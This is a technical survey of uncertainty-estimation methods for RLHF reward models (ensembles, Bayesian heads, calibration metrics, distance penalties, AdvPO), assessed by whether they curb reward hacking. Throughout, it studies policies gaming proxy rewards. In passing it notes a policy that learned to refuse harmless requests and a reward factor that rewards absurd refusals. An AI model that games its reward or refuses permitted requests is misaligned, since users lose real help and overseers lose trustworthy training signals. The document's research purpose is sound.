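A reward model can also be trained to output a variance directly, along with its score. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, did this with 8-billion-parameter Llama models and a dataset that rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each attribute, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s. Apart from a constant, its loss on a rating R is

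log s + (R − m)²/(2s²).

Suppose half the ratings for one kind of answer are 4 and half are 2. The loss is lowest at m = 3 and s = 1, and a million more ratings with the same split would not change that. This variance measures disagreement between raters, plus any pattern in the ratings that the model hasn't learned. A Laplace variance shrinks with more comparisons, even if people disagree as much as before. With 10,000 comparisons about detail instead of 100, and the same 73-to-27 split, it would fall from 0.047 to 0.0005.

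For a response unlike any in the training data, s is an extrapolation, and nothing in the loss makes it large. Lou and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty from missing training data as the largest gap between the scores of an ensemble of three such models. They used arithmetic problems as unfamiliar inputs, and both the gap and the single model's variance rose. But they chose arithmetic because language models are bad at it, so the test doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from difficult ones.

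They also measured uncertainty with a model other than their most accurate one. They trained the most accurate model to match each rating with a random draw from its own distribution, which has an expected squared error of (m − R)² + s². Minimizing this error pushes the variance toward zero. This version reached 92.9% on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The version trained with the loss above reached 91.7%, slightly below the 92.0% of a model with no variance output.

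Penalizing uncertain responses still improved policies. Without a penalty, the policy trained by reinforcement learning beat its starting model 60.2% of the time, according to a GPT-4 judge. Penalizing responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold raised this win rate significantly, although stricter thresholds helped less than the loosest one tested. A measure of disagreement can be useful because noisy scores are poor training signals whatever the cause, even if penalizing differences in taste also makes answers blander.

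### Learning a variance from comparisons alone

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gets a variance from ordinary comparisons, without attribute ratings. The model gives each response a normal distribution of scores. The difference between two responses' scores then has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂², and the model predicts a choice by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over that difference.

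Spreading out the scores moves this prediction toward 50%. When one response leads by 1 point and there is no spread, the model predicts a 73% chance that people choose it. With a standard deviation of 2 for the difference, it predicts about 65%. The spread raises the loss by 0.12 when people choose the leading response and lowers it by 0.26 when they choose the other. It therefore lowers the average loss if people choose the other response in more than about 31% of such comparisons. The variance grows where labels conflict with predictions, mostly where people disagree with each other.

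Comparisons of a single pair can't separate a noisy preference from a weak one, because a lead of 0.62 points with no spread also predicts 65%. The way the network shares information across many pairs distinguishes the two, so the variance depends partly on how the network generalizes.

In one test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. Their uncertainty measure rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became consistent. A measure of disagreement should behave this way. The measure was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary English chat, which suggests that it responds to unfamiliar inputs.

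That measure is the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of other responses, which worked better as a penalty than the variance. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap by 0.88 if their means are 1 point apart and by 0.14 if they are 4 points apart. A response with an unusually high score can therefore get a smaller penalty than an average one, even if the high score is a mistake. A wider distribution only partly offsets this. If the high-scoring response had a standard deviation of 4, the overlap would rise from 0.14 to 0.54.

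The policy experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The table gives the policy's best win rate against GPT-4o's answers, as judged by GPT-4o mini, and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward | Best win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, worst case | 50.3% | 896 |
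| Five models, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Mean minus overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

Compared with a single ordinary reward model, the overlap penalty delayed the decline in win rate by 320 steps and raised the peak by 5.6 points. It also beat the five-model ensembles while using only one reward model. The policy trained with the ordinary model had begun refusing harmless requests, while the policy trained with the penalty answered them normally.

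### Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling

The methods so far keep the usual reward model and add a spread to its score. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the model calculates the score. It is a sum over 1,024 factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄.

θ measures how strongly each factor is present in a response, and Φ gives the weight of each factor, which is the same for all responses. (This θ is not the weight vector of the Laplace method.) Both θ and Φ are random. The spread of θ is meant to capture noise in preferences, and the spread of Φ is meant to capture uncertainty about the weights. The language model's network is deterministic. Its output determines a distribution over θ for each response, and training draws samples from that distribution.

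None of these numbers can be negative, so factors can only add to the score. In an ordinary final layer, large positive and negative terms can cancel, which makes it hard to tell what the model rewards. Here, the model can reduce a misleading factor's effect only by moving its weight or its presence toward zero, and the priors and network design encourage many such zeros. Duan and colleagues hope this sparsity will remove accidental cues such as length.

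A factor for bad behavior can't have a negative weight, though. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds to both appropriate safety refusals and absurd ones. Its strongest example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor raises the score in both cases, so other factors must make the better answer score higher.

The results on length are mixed. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the new one. But the ordinary model ranked only about one-third of these pairs correctly, and the new model improved on that by less than 3 percentage points, so it still preferred the worse answer most of the time.

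In best-of-n tests with up to 405 responses (a KL divergence of about 5 nats), the new model's choices kept a higher gold score as n increased, while the ordinary model showed reward hacking. When built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 40,000 comparisons, the new model reached 72.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary model and 65.2% for an ensemble of three. Some of the gain may come from the new model's learning rate, which was five times that of the baselines.

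The reinforcement learning results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks for two Llama policies. The individual benchmark scores imply gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, because the averages printed for the starting models are too low. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks, one for trivia and one for reading comprehension. These tests measure knowledge and skills more than reward hacking.

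Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from one trained policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%, with the rest tied. This suggests that training improved the answers, but showing that the new reward model was responsible would require a comparison with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

### How Bayesian these methods are

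Duan and colleagues' method minimizes the loss on the comparisons plus η times a KL penalty for departing from the priors. For the factors of individual responses, Bayes' rule implies η = 1 for each comparison, but the experiments used 0.00001. Spread in these factors always raises the average loss, so only the penalty keeps training from shrinking the spread toward zero. With so weak a penalty, the remaining spread can't be read as a true posterior. For the shared weights Φ, the correct η with 40,000 comparisons would be 1/40,000, or 0.000025, which is much closer to the value used. The method may still work well to prevent overfitting.

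The choice of prior similarly determines how confident the reward model becomes in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026). The model reads a few example comparisons and outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The right prior depends on the examples and has no simple formula, so the paper uses a uniform one.

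Hong and colleagues prove that when the penalty for departing from this prior has weight w, the loss on one pair is lowest at a mean of (1 + 1/w)/(2 + 1/w). With w = 1, the mean is 2/3, which is the correct Bayesian result after one vote. But their training divides the weight by the number of examples. With 16 examples, w can be 1/16, which raises the mean to 17/18, as if 16 people had voted for the same answer. The examples concern other prompts, and the formula doesn't account for how relevant they are. The loss pushes a trained network toward this optimum, though the network won't reach it for every pair.

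The prior also matters in the Laplace approximation, especially where there are no data. If nobody had compared answers that differed in praise, B's three units of praise would add 9/λ to its variance, which is 9 when λ = 1 and 0.09 when λ = 100. No available comparison could show which is right. Yang and colleagues' original method chooses λ by estimating which value makes the training data most probable. That value reflects the directions the data cover, but it also sets the uncertainty in all the others.

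The Laplace posterior also covers only the region around one solution. A network may have several separate solutions that fit the comparisons equally well, perhaps one that relies on length and another on factual detail. A normal distribution around the first gives essentially no probability to the second, whereas an ensemble has some chance of finding both. The posterior also treats the frozen pretrained weights as certain, so it misses the errors from pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

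Even an exact posterior gives no probability to a reward function that the model can't represent. Suppose an answer's true value is L − L²/10, where L is its length in hundreds of words, so value rises with length up to 500 words and falls beyond that. The reward model assumes that value is linear in length, and all the training comparisons are between 200-word and 100-word answers.

The longer answer is better by 0.7 in these comparisons, so the model learns a slope of about 0.7 per 100 words. After 10,000 comparisons, it predicts that a 1,000-word answer is better than a 100-word one by 6.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the longer answer is actually worse by 0.9. With 100 comparisons, the standard deviation would have been about 1.9, so more data make the model more confident in a wrong prediction. A neural network can represent more complicated patterns, but the Laplace approximation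 covers only straight-line changes around one trained solution.

A variance penalty or an agent's own uncertainty would do little to prevent 1,000-word answers here, just as they would do little about an error that all ensemble members share.

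## Does estimated uncertainty predict a reward model's errors?

An uncertainty penalty can prevent reward hacking only if uncertain scores are more likely to be wrong. Experiments that train a policy test this indirectly, because a better policy can also come from averaging out noise or from a more accurate reward model. Two studies tested the uncertainty estimates directly, without training a policy against them.

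### Choosing labels by disagreement

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built their ensembles from copies of a small, 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher language model. They gave each copy a randomly initialized final layer, then fine-tuned the whole copy on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. To make the ensemble members differ more, they used a form of bootstrapping, training each member on a random half of the comparisons and counting each comparison in that half twice.

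If disagreement between members shows what the ensemble has yet to learn, it should help to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the program drew 16 unlabeled comparisons and revealed the human choice for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried four ways to pick the one:

- at random
- the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member
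- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most

None of the other three rules did significantly better than random choice across five training runs. Gleave and Irving suspect that the 50% rule failed because it favors comparisons on which people disagree, where one more label adds little information. The ensemble's disagreement was meant to separate that kind of uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge, but selecting comparisons by it didn't help either. Later studies with other methods have had more success.

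The ensemble's disagreement might have been a poor guide to its error, or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving needed to know how wrong the ensemble was on each comparison. One person's choice isn't enough to measure this, because if the ensemble predicts a 70% chance that people prefer summary A and one person picks B, the prediction may still be exactly right. Measuring the true percentage to within 10 points would take about 100 people per comparison.

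They therefore trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of them, and measured each error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. They then ranked the comparisons by error and by disagreement and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong, and 0 would mean that their disagreement did not help predict its errors.

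The correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error (r²). Larger models did modestly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

### Why the average can be right when the disagreement is uninformative

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among all comparisons where it gives A a 70% chance, people should choose A 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving's ensembles were fairly well calibrated, especially with larger models and more data. The following invented example shows how a model can be calibrated even when its estimated uncertainty correlates only weakly with its errors.

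| Comparison | Ensemble's average prediction | True probability | Error (points) | Spread between members (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72% | 2 | 6 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 5 | 3 |
| C | 70% | 78% | 8 | 9 |
| D | 70% | 80% | 10 | 4 |
| E | 70% | 55% | 15 | 7 |

The true probabilities average 70%, so the individual errors cancel out and the predictions are perfectly calibrated as a group. But the rank correlation between error and spread is only 0.3. An assistant that consulted a person on the two comparisons with the widest spread would ask about C and E and act alone on D, which has the second-largest error.

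Training directly encourages calibration, because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match people's choices. But training does nothing to make ensemble members disagree more where their average is wrong. Good calibration on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty penalty will target the responses the ensemble scores wrongly.

Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation between estimated uncertainty and error to the ensemble members' shared pretrained model. They therefore suggest that developers may need to pretrain several language models, though they speculate that thousands of members might also be enough. Their evidence comes from small models and a single task. The oracle used to judge errors was also a reward model, so any mistakes the ensemble learned from it didn't count as errors.

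### Confident and right, confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

- **Head ensemble:** 20 small networks that each compute a score from the same frozen language model's features.
- **LoRA ensemble:** eight sets of adapters, each with its own final layer.
- **Dropout:** a policy trained directly on comparisons, whose implied reward for a response depends on how much more probable training made it. Randomly switching off some of the final features 20 times gives 20 slightly different rewards.
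- **Bayesian linear head:** a single linear layer on a frozen language model, with a Laplace posterior over the layer's weights.

The ETH Zurich team trained these models on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench. Some started from Qwen3, a general language model, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

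Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty, which together define an interval around the score. RewardUQ calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. In this invented example, people preferred the first response in every pair:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | Right, confident |
| 1.2 ± 0.6 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | Right, not confident |
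| 0.3 ± 0.7 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | Wrong, not confident |
| 0.1 ± 0.2 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | Wrong, confident |

A useful uncertainty estimate should produce many predictions like the first and few like the last. If a reward model gets T comparisons right and F wrong, and is confident about CT of the right ones and CF of the wrong ones, its ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Here are three invented reward models that each get 80 of 100 comparisons right:

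| Reward model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Bolder | 60 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |

The cautious model ranks first because it is confident in half of its correct predictions but in only a tenth of its errors. The always-confident model, whose intervals have no width, comes second even though it provides no information about uncertainty. If it got 90 comparisons right instead of 80, its score would rise to 0.62, so a high ranking score can come from accuracy alone.

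The order also depends on the 0.2, which the team chose as a compromise between accuracy and confidence. If it were 0, the three models would score 0.40, 0.15 and 0. If it were 1, they would score 0.38, 0.48 and 0.60, which reverses the order of the cautious and always-confident models.

The width of the intervals is also a choice, which RewardUQ sets at twice the estimated uncertainty for the head ensemble and dropout, but at half the estimated uncertainty for the Bayesian head. Its Bayesian head also uses an approximation that gives every comparison a weight of 1 instead of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Where the data dominate the prior, this at least halves the standard deviation. The intervals are therefore adjustable margins rather than exact posterior intervals.

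### Are the bounds calibrated?

The intervals also give a range for the probability that people prefer one response. In the second pair of the first table, the preferred response leads by 0.4 points, which means a probability of 60% under the Bradley-Terry model. At the most favorable ends of the two intervals, it leads by 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 points, which gives 82%. At the least favorable ends, it trails by 0.7 points, which gives 33%.

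RewardUQ checks these numbers by sorting comparisons into groups with similar predictions and comparing each group's average with what people chose. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. For the bounds, only violations count: a lower bound adds to the error if it is above the observed frequency. Here is an invented example with three groups of equal size:

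| Predicted | Range | Observed | Prediction error (points) | Lower-bound error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45–73% | 58% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 65–83% | 70% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 82–95% | 75% | 15 | 7 |

The ECE is 7.3 points, usually written as 0.073. RewardUQ also counts every comparison with its two responses swapped. The swapped groups add no lower-bound violations here, so averaging the 7-point violation over all six groups gives a bound error of about 0.012. Using upper bounds would give the same result, because a lower bound of 82% for one response is an upper bound of 18% for the other.

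A model could get a perfect bound error by giving every comparison a range from 0% to 100%. The ranking score discourages this, because such a model would never be confident. Averaging within groups can also hide errors in both directions, as in the example with the five comparisons.

### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets.

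For these two methods, which leave the language model frozen, the starting model mattered more than the choice between them. Both did much better starting from Skywork than from the general Qwen3 models. With Qwen3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can change the underlying features. Skywork's advantage included higher accuracy as well as more confident correct predictions, so the ranking score doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimates improved. RewardUQ still concludes that most earlier studies, which usually started from general models, could have used a better starting point.

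As models grew, the ranking score improved by less and less, which RewardUQ attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence. Confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. RewardUQ's calibration diagrams, which compare models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, complicate this explanation. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% but were slightly overconfident when they were more certain. So larger models may make more confident errors partly because they are confident more often.

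Calibration was otherwise similar across methods. The ECE was usually below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, although the head ensemble's bound error jumped with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The team had used calibration on UltraFeedback to choose training settings, so these results are for models already tuned for calibration.

### Calibration after optimization

RewardBench contains a fixed set of responses, and Gleave and Irving's summaries came from an existing dataset. Neither study tested responses that a policy had learned to write because they scored highly. For example, a reward model might give an 80% chance of success to two kinds of response: ordinary ones, which succeed 80% of the time, and odd ones, which succeed 30% of the time. If 2% of a benchmark's responses are odd, 79% succeed overall and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. If optimization raises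 the share of odd responses to 60%, only 50% succeed overall, and the model's estimate is 30 points too high.

A benchmark could fail to reveal the problem even if it included the odd responses. Best-of-1,000 selects roughly the top 0.1% of a policy's responses. If such responses made up 0.1% of a test set and the reward model's predictions for all of them were completely wrong, those errors would add at most 0.001 to the ECE.

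More data from the starting policy may not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training it on unlimited comparisons gives the best fit for the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for the trained policy's. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that have become more probable under the current policy. If both responses in a pair have become twice as probable, the pair counts four times as much. This improved the final policies on summarization and chat, but it can't correct for kinds of response that are missing from the old data.

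Formal guarantees have the same problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use conformal prediction, which widens a model's intervals until they cover the right share of a held-out calibration set. With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90%, the method ranks the responses by how wide an interval each would need and uses the 90th-narrowest width. If a new response is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so the interval covers its reward at least 90% of the time. There is no reason to expect exchangeability when the new response comes from a policy trained to find high scores. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking when they use the intervals to give uncertain responses less weight in training, but the coverage guarantee doesn't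 explain that result.

Another approach derives the intervals from a statistical model of the raters. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate both the reward and how reliable different raters are, and choose the response whose interval has the highest lower bound. Their intervals are valid for large samples if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If it has a different form, the intervals can be narrow and wrong, as in the earlier example about answer length.

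### Measurements during training

A few recent studies have checked reward models on the policy's own outputs, mostly in mathematics, where a program can verify the answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provide the most direct test in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They converted a language model with about 26 billion parameters into a judge that estimates the probability that a solution is correct without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and froze it. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps to maximize the probability the judge assigned to its solutions, and recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 solutions was correct.

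The judge's ECE on these solutions was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying language model but read the probability from its ordinary output. The better-calibrated judge underestimated the policy's accuracy by 4 to 6 points throughout, and there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. Training with it raised the policy's score on 500 math problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the true answers were the reward. The other judge raised the score to 75.5%, a difference within the noise, so halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy.

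The result was worse on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed. The judge gave solutions to these problems an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 89% of the time. The share of wrong solutions that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% during training, so the policy doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute it to calibrating the judge on a set with many more correct answers.

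*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a similar pattern for process reward models, which estimate whether a partly finished solution will lead to the right answer. These models overestimated the chance of success more when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Fine-tuning them for calibration largely removed this bias.

These results are about correctness, which has a definite answer, and Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their own company's model. The results also cover only the judge's overall probability, not a separate estimate of what the judge doesn't know. A judge that gives every solution a 77% chance of being correct is calibrated if 77% are correct, but those probabilities can't distinguish the wrong solutions from the correct ones.

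Evidence about ensemble disagreement during optimization is weaker. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy against three reward models and tracked its accuracy on grade-school math. They compared three starting policies, which earlier training had kept close to the original model to different degrees. Average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09 across the three, and their measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146. But two measures would rank three policies in the same order by chance one time in six. The paper describes the correlations within each run only as moderate, higher and highest. It also reports a negative gap between proxy and true reward throughout and interprets this as the proxy being too high, although by its own definition a negative gap means the proxy was too low. The reward models were trained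 on general chat comparisons, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between chat quality and mathematical accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether disagreement among reward models helps with best-of-32 selection. Five reward models scored a small language model's answers to math problems, with 120 problems reserved for the final test. Ranking answers by their mean score led to a correct choice on 10.0% of those problems. Ranking by the lowest score or penalizing disagreement raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using five models instead of one raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points on average and reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. The benefit came from averaging, as it had in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. However, with so few correct answers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the penalty.

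Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can determine whether the ensemble's members share an error, so finding out requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

For helpfulness, that evidence would have to come from people. To check calibration after optimization, developers could collect one vote, rather than 100, on each of several hundred pairs of the trained policy's responses. They could then group the pairs by predicted probability and compare the predictions in each group with the votes. This would show whether the reward model had become overconfident on average. Developers would need repeated votes on the same pairs to find out whether the model's uncertainty identifies the individual responses it gets wrong.

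## Penalizing responses that are unlike the training data

The reward models in an ensemble can all make the same error, so Eisenstein and colleagues suggested estimating uncertainty from a response's distance to the training data. That distance can be large even when all the models agree.

Reward models do seem to make more errors on responses that are unlike their training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the reward model's training responses. They then checked a policy's responses for tokens that this model ruled out. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained no such tokens, but on only 58.1% when they contained any. Responses with such tokens also became more common as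 training went on. Their method gives these tokens the lowest possible value and leaves all other values unchanged. Most other methods use a graded penalty, which also changes the scores of familiar responses.

### Learning what typical responses look like

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a penalty that they call caution. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations where a prediction network makes large errors. Caution subtracts the prediction error instead:

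1. Run a response through the first ten layers of the frozen reward model and record the resulting features, T(x, y).
2. Have the policy write ordinary responses to a set of prompts, and train a second network, P, to reproduce their features. This requires no human labels.
3. For a new response, calculate the squared error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. In best-of-n, return the response with the highest r(x, y) − λα(x, y).

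The predictor was trained to minimize its error on typical responses, so its error on similar responses should be small. Nothing in the training makes it accurate on other responses.

Suppose the reward model computes a feature 2u + v, where u and v describe a response, and v was 0 in every training response. The predictor starts from random weights, say 0.5u − v. Training can correct only the weight on u, so the predictor ends up as 2u − v, with a squared error of 4v². The error is zero for a typical response, where v is 0, and grows as v moves away from 0. Yu and colleagues prove more general versions of this for linear networks and for a simple two-layer network.

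A predictor that generalizes too well is less useful, because its errors no longer distinguish unfamiliar responses from familiar ones. On grade-school math, predictors with the reward model's architecture reproduced its features about twice as accurately as simpler predictors, but led to slightly worse choices of response. The choice of features also affected the results. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution.

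Caution measures how far a response is from the policy's usual responses, using them as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If the reward model never learned to judge those usual responses, it may score them wrongly without Caution applying any penalty.

### Caution in best-of-n

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and a small open reward model selected one of its n answers, with n up to 512. A selection counted as correct only if the final answer was right. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder math problems (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct selections at the best n and at n = 512.

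| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best n | 79.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K, n = 512 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, best n | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| MATH-500, n = 512 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, best n | 17.3 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline in accuracy on GSM8K. The paper reports a 15.5% gain over the reward model's final accuracy, but this is a relative gain, and it matches a comparison of caution's best result with the reward model's result at 512 samples. When both use 512 samples, caution's accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher. The paper also says that accuracy with caution rises steadily with the number of samples, although it fell by 1.5 points from its peak.

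On the two harder tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model, when the system returned the response whose features were easiest to predict. So the penalty did not make the reward model's scores useful on these tasks, and combining the two still led to a large decline on BIG-Bench Hard. The experiments don't include majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and would have been a natural comparison for a rule that favors typical responses.

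Much of the benefit seems to come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer after a row of number signs. Yu and colleagues explain that most responses to the easier problems contained the right answer, but some ignored the format, and the penalty filtered those out. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long solution with a wrong answer and no number signs. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Filtering out such responses is useful, but a simple format check could catch some of them.

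The penalty was also very strong. The reward and the penalty were each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then combined using a weight λ between 0 (reward model alone) and 1 (penalty alone). The paper gives λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main results fit 0.8, because accuracy at n = 512 was only 72.5% with 0.2. At 0.8, a response that is one standard deviation more unusual needs a reward four standard deviations higher to compensate. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 512 is only about three standard deviations above the mean.

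Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that rewards are linear, features are normally distributed, and the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar features. If s is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true reward, ordinary best-of-n achieves a share 1/√(1 + s²) of the best available reward, or 71% when the two standard deviations are equal. With caution, the shortfall stays below a constant as n grows, so the share approaches 100%. But ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving with n in this setting, so the theorem doesn't cover the decline that caution was designed to prevent.

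### Adversarial policy optimization

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use distance in reinforcement learning. Their method, AdvPO, starts from the reward model's last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of features: r = φ·e(x, y). The uncertainty of a score is

U(x, y) = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all training responses.

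Here b sets the level of confidence, and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. If the training responses often had large values of a feature, M is large in that direction and the feature adds little uncertainty.

The formula resembles the Laplace variance for a final layer, but it adds up the features of individual responses instead of the differences within each pair, so it measures how familiar a response is. If both responses in every pair praised the user equally, praise would count as familiar even though the comparisons would provide no information about its value. The proof that U bounds the reward model's error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network.

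Most uncertainty penalties lower each response's score separately. AdvPO instead looks for the single set of weights φ that is worst for the policy as a whole, among all those within a distance b of the trained weights φ̂ (as measured by M). It also compares the policy with a set of acceptable reference responses, such as answers written by people. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of the reference responses. The policy's worst-case advantage is then

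φ̂·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

AdvPO trains the policy to maximize this quantity minus the usual KL penalty.

AdvPO's penalty depends on the average features of the responses, so it can be much smaller than the average of penalties calculated separately for each response. Suppose half of the policy's responses have +3 units of an unfamiliar feature and half have −3, each unit adds 0.5 to the uncertainty, and the reference responses average zero. Separate penalties would subtract 1.5 from every response's reward. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because any weight on the feature that lowers the reward for half of the responses raises it for the other half by the same amount. If all the policy's responses had +3 units, AdvPO would also subtract 1.5, unless the reference responses averaged +3 too.

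Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty measure with Llama reward models of 7 billion parameters and a gold model of 13 billion. During ordinary training, the measure rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts, and using five models didn't fix this. Ordinary training led to overoptimization, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the policy close to its starting point. But distance from the training data and reward error both tend to grow as a policy changes, so the measure's rise alongside the gap is weaker evidence that it can identify individual overrated responses.

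They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies using a mixture of GPT-4 and human judgments. The table gives AdvPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points:

| AdvPO compared with | Assistant replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | +11 | +57 |
| PPO with reference responses | +10.5 | +16 |
| The same uncertainty, as a separate penalty | +11.5 | +37 |
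| Ensemble of three 3B models with a penalty | +12.5 | +57 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | +6 | +57 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but on summaries most of its advantage over ordinary PPO seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO also used them, AdvPO's margin fell from 57 points to 16. With a fixed reward model, subtracting a reference response's score doesn't change which policy is best, so any benefit to PPO must come from how training proceeds.

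On summaries, AdvPO without reference responses lost to the full method by as much as ordinary PPO did. The separate penalty lost to the full method by less, and it beat ordinary PPO by 20 points in a direct comparison. So the worst-case calculation may be too pessimistic to help much on summaries without good references.

### What pessimism costs

A distance penalty lowers the scores of all unusual responses, including good ones. On GSM8K, unusual responses are often badly formatted, and typical ones are mostly right because the policy usually solves the problem. But an original story, or a new approach to a problem that the policy normally gets wrong, might be unusual because it is better. With λ = 0.8, caution gives a response with a reward of 3 and an unfamiliarity of 1 a score of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, which ranks it below an average response.

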